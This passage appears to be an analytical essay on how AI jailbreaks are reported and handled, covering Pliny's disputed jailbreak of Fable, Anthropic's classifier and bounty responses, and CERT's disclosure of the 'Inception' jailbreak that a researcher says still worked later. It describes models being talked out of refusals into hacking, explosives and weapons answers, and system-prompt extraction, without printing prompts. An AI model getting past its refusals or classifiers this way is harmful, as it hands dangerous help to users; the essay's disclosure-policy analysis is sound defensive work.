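A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator made the disputed claim to have jailbroken Fable soon after its launch. The evidence was screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, plus what appeared to be Fable's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable hadn't written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also said that Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.

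Screenshots can't settle such a dispute, because a user can easily mistake the fallback model's answer for Fable's. A reporter needs to record which model produced each reply. When Anthropic said that this was not a jailbreak, it also used a demanding definition, which required meaningful help with high-risk activities. The model's trained refusals are safeguards too, and getting past them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though perhaps one that would rate CJS-0. The system prompt matters less, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. An outside assessor with the full transcripts could have checked both sides' claims, but the only judge was Anthropic, the company under criticism.

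Logs help staff reproduce a jailbreak and contain it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a change that it says has lost it some goodwill. Staff can search those records for other people who used the reported technique before the service was repaired.

People who find jailbreaks also need to know where to report them. An earlier version of Anthropic's public bug-bounty policy excluded jailbreaks and gave an email address for reporting them. A separate bounty on HackerOne covers universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a test copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. Amazon's technique was too narrow to count as universal. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model, and this one would cover a finding like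 Amazon's. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

A reporter's choice of whom to tell first can affect the outcome. Kahn writes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A written report to the provider, with enough detail to repeat the test, would have let both sides argue about the same facts. Publishing too early can also do harm, because a public technique gets the top score for discoverability. But a reporter who never publishes removes much of the pressure on the provider to fix the flaw.

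The CERT Coordination Center's handling of Inception shows the usual compromise. It notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others on 6 March 2025 and published its note on 25 April, 50 days later. X, which runs Grok, had only 17 days. According to the note, several companies had altered their services in response. The note includes no statement from Anthropic, but DeepSeek replied that the problem was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's design.

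Inception came up again in December 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article, relays a complaint that a security researcher made in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The researcher had worked with CERT staff on seven jailbreaks, two of which affected Claude, and Anthropic had marked those two as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says Anthropic didn't answer emails about this.

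This is one person's account, and it conflicts with Anthropic's claims about its classifiers less directly than it may seem to, because the forbidden answers in the original research included drug and petrol-bomb recipes, which the company may leave to the model's own refusals. They also included advice on enriching uranium for weapons, where a success would be more worrying. The complaint is still serious if it is accurate, because rerunning a known prompt is the easiest test a provider can do.

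Inception may have come back because Anthropic has released many models since March 2025, and a fix trained into one model may not carry over to the next. "Resolved" might also mean only that somebody had closed the report. A provider can avoid both problems by adding every confirmed jailbreak to a permanent set of tests and running the whole set before each release. It should close a report only after recording the version it retested, the date and the result, and should send that record to the person who reported the jailbreak.
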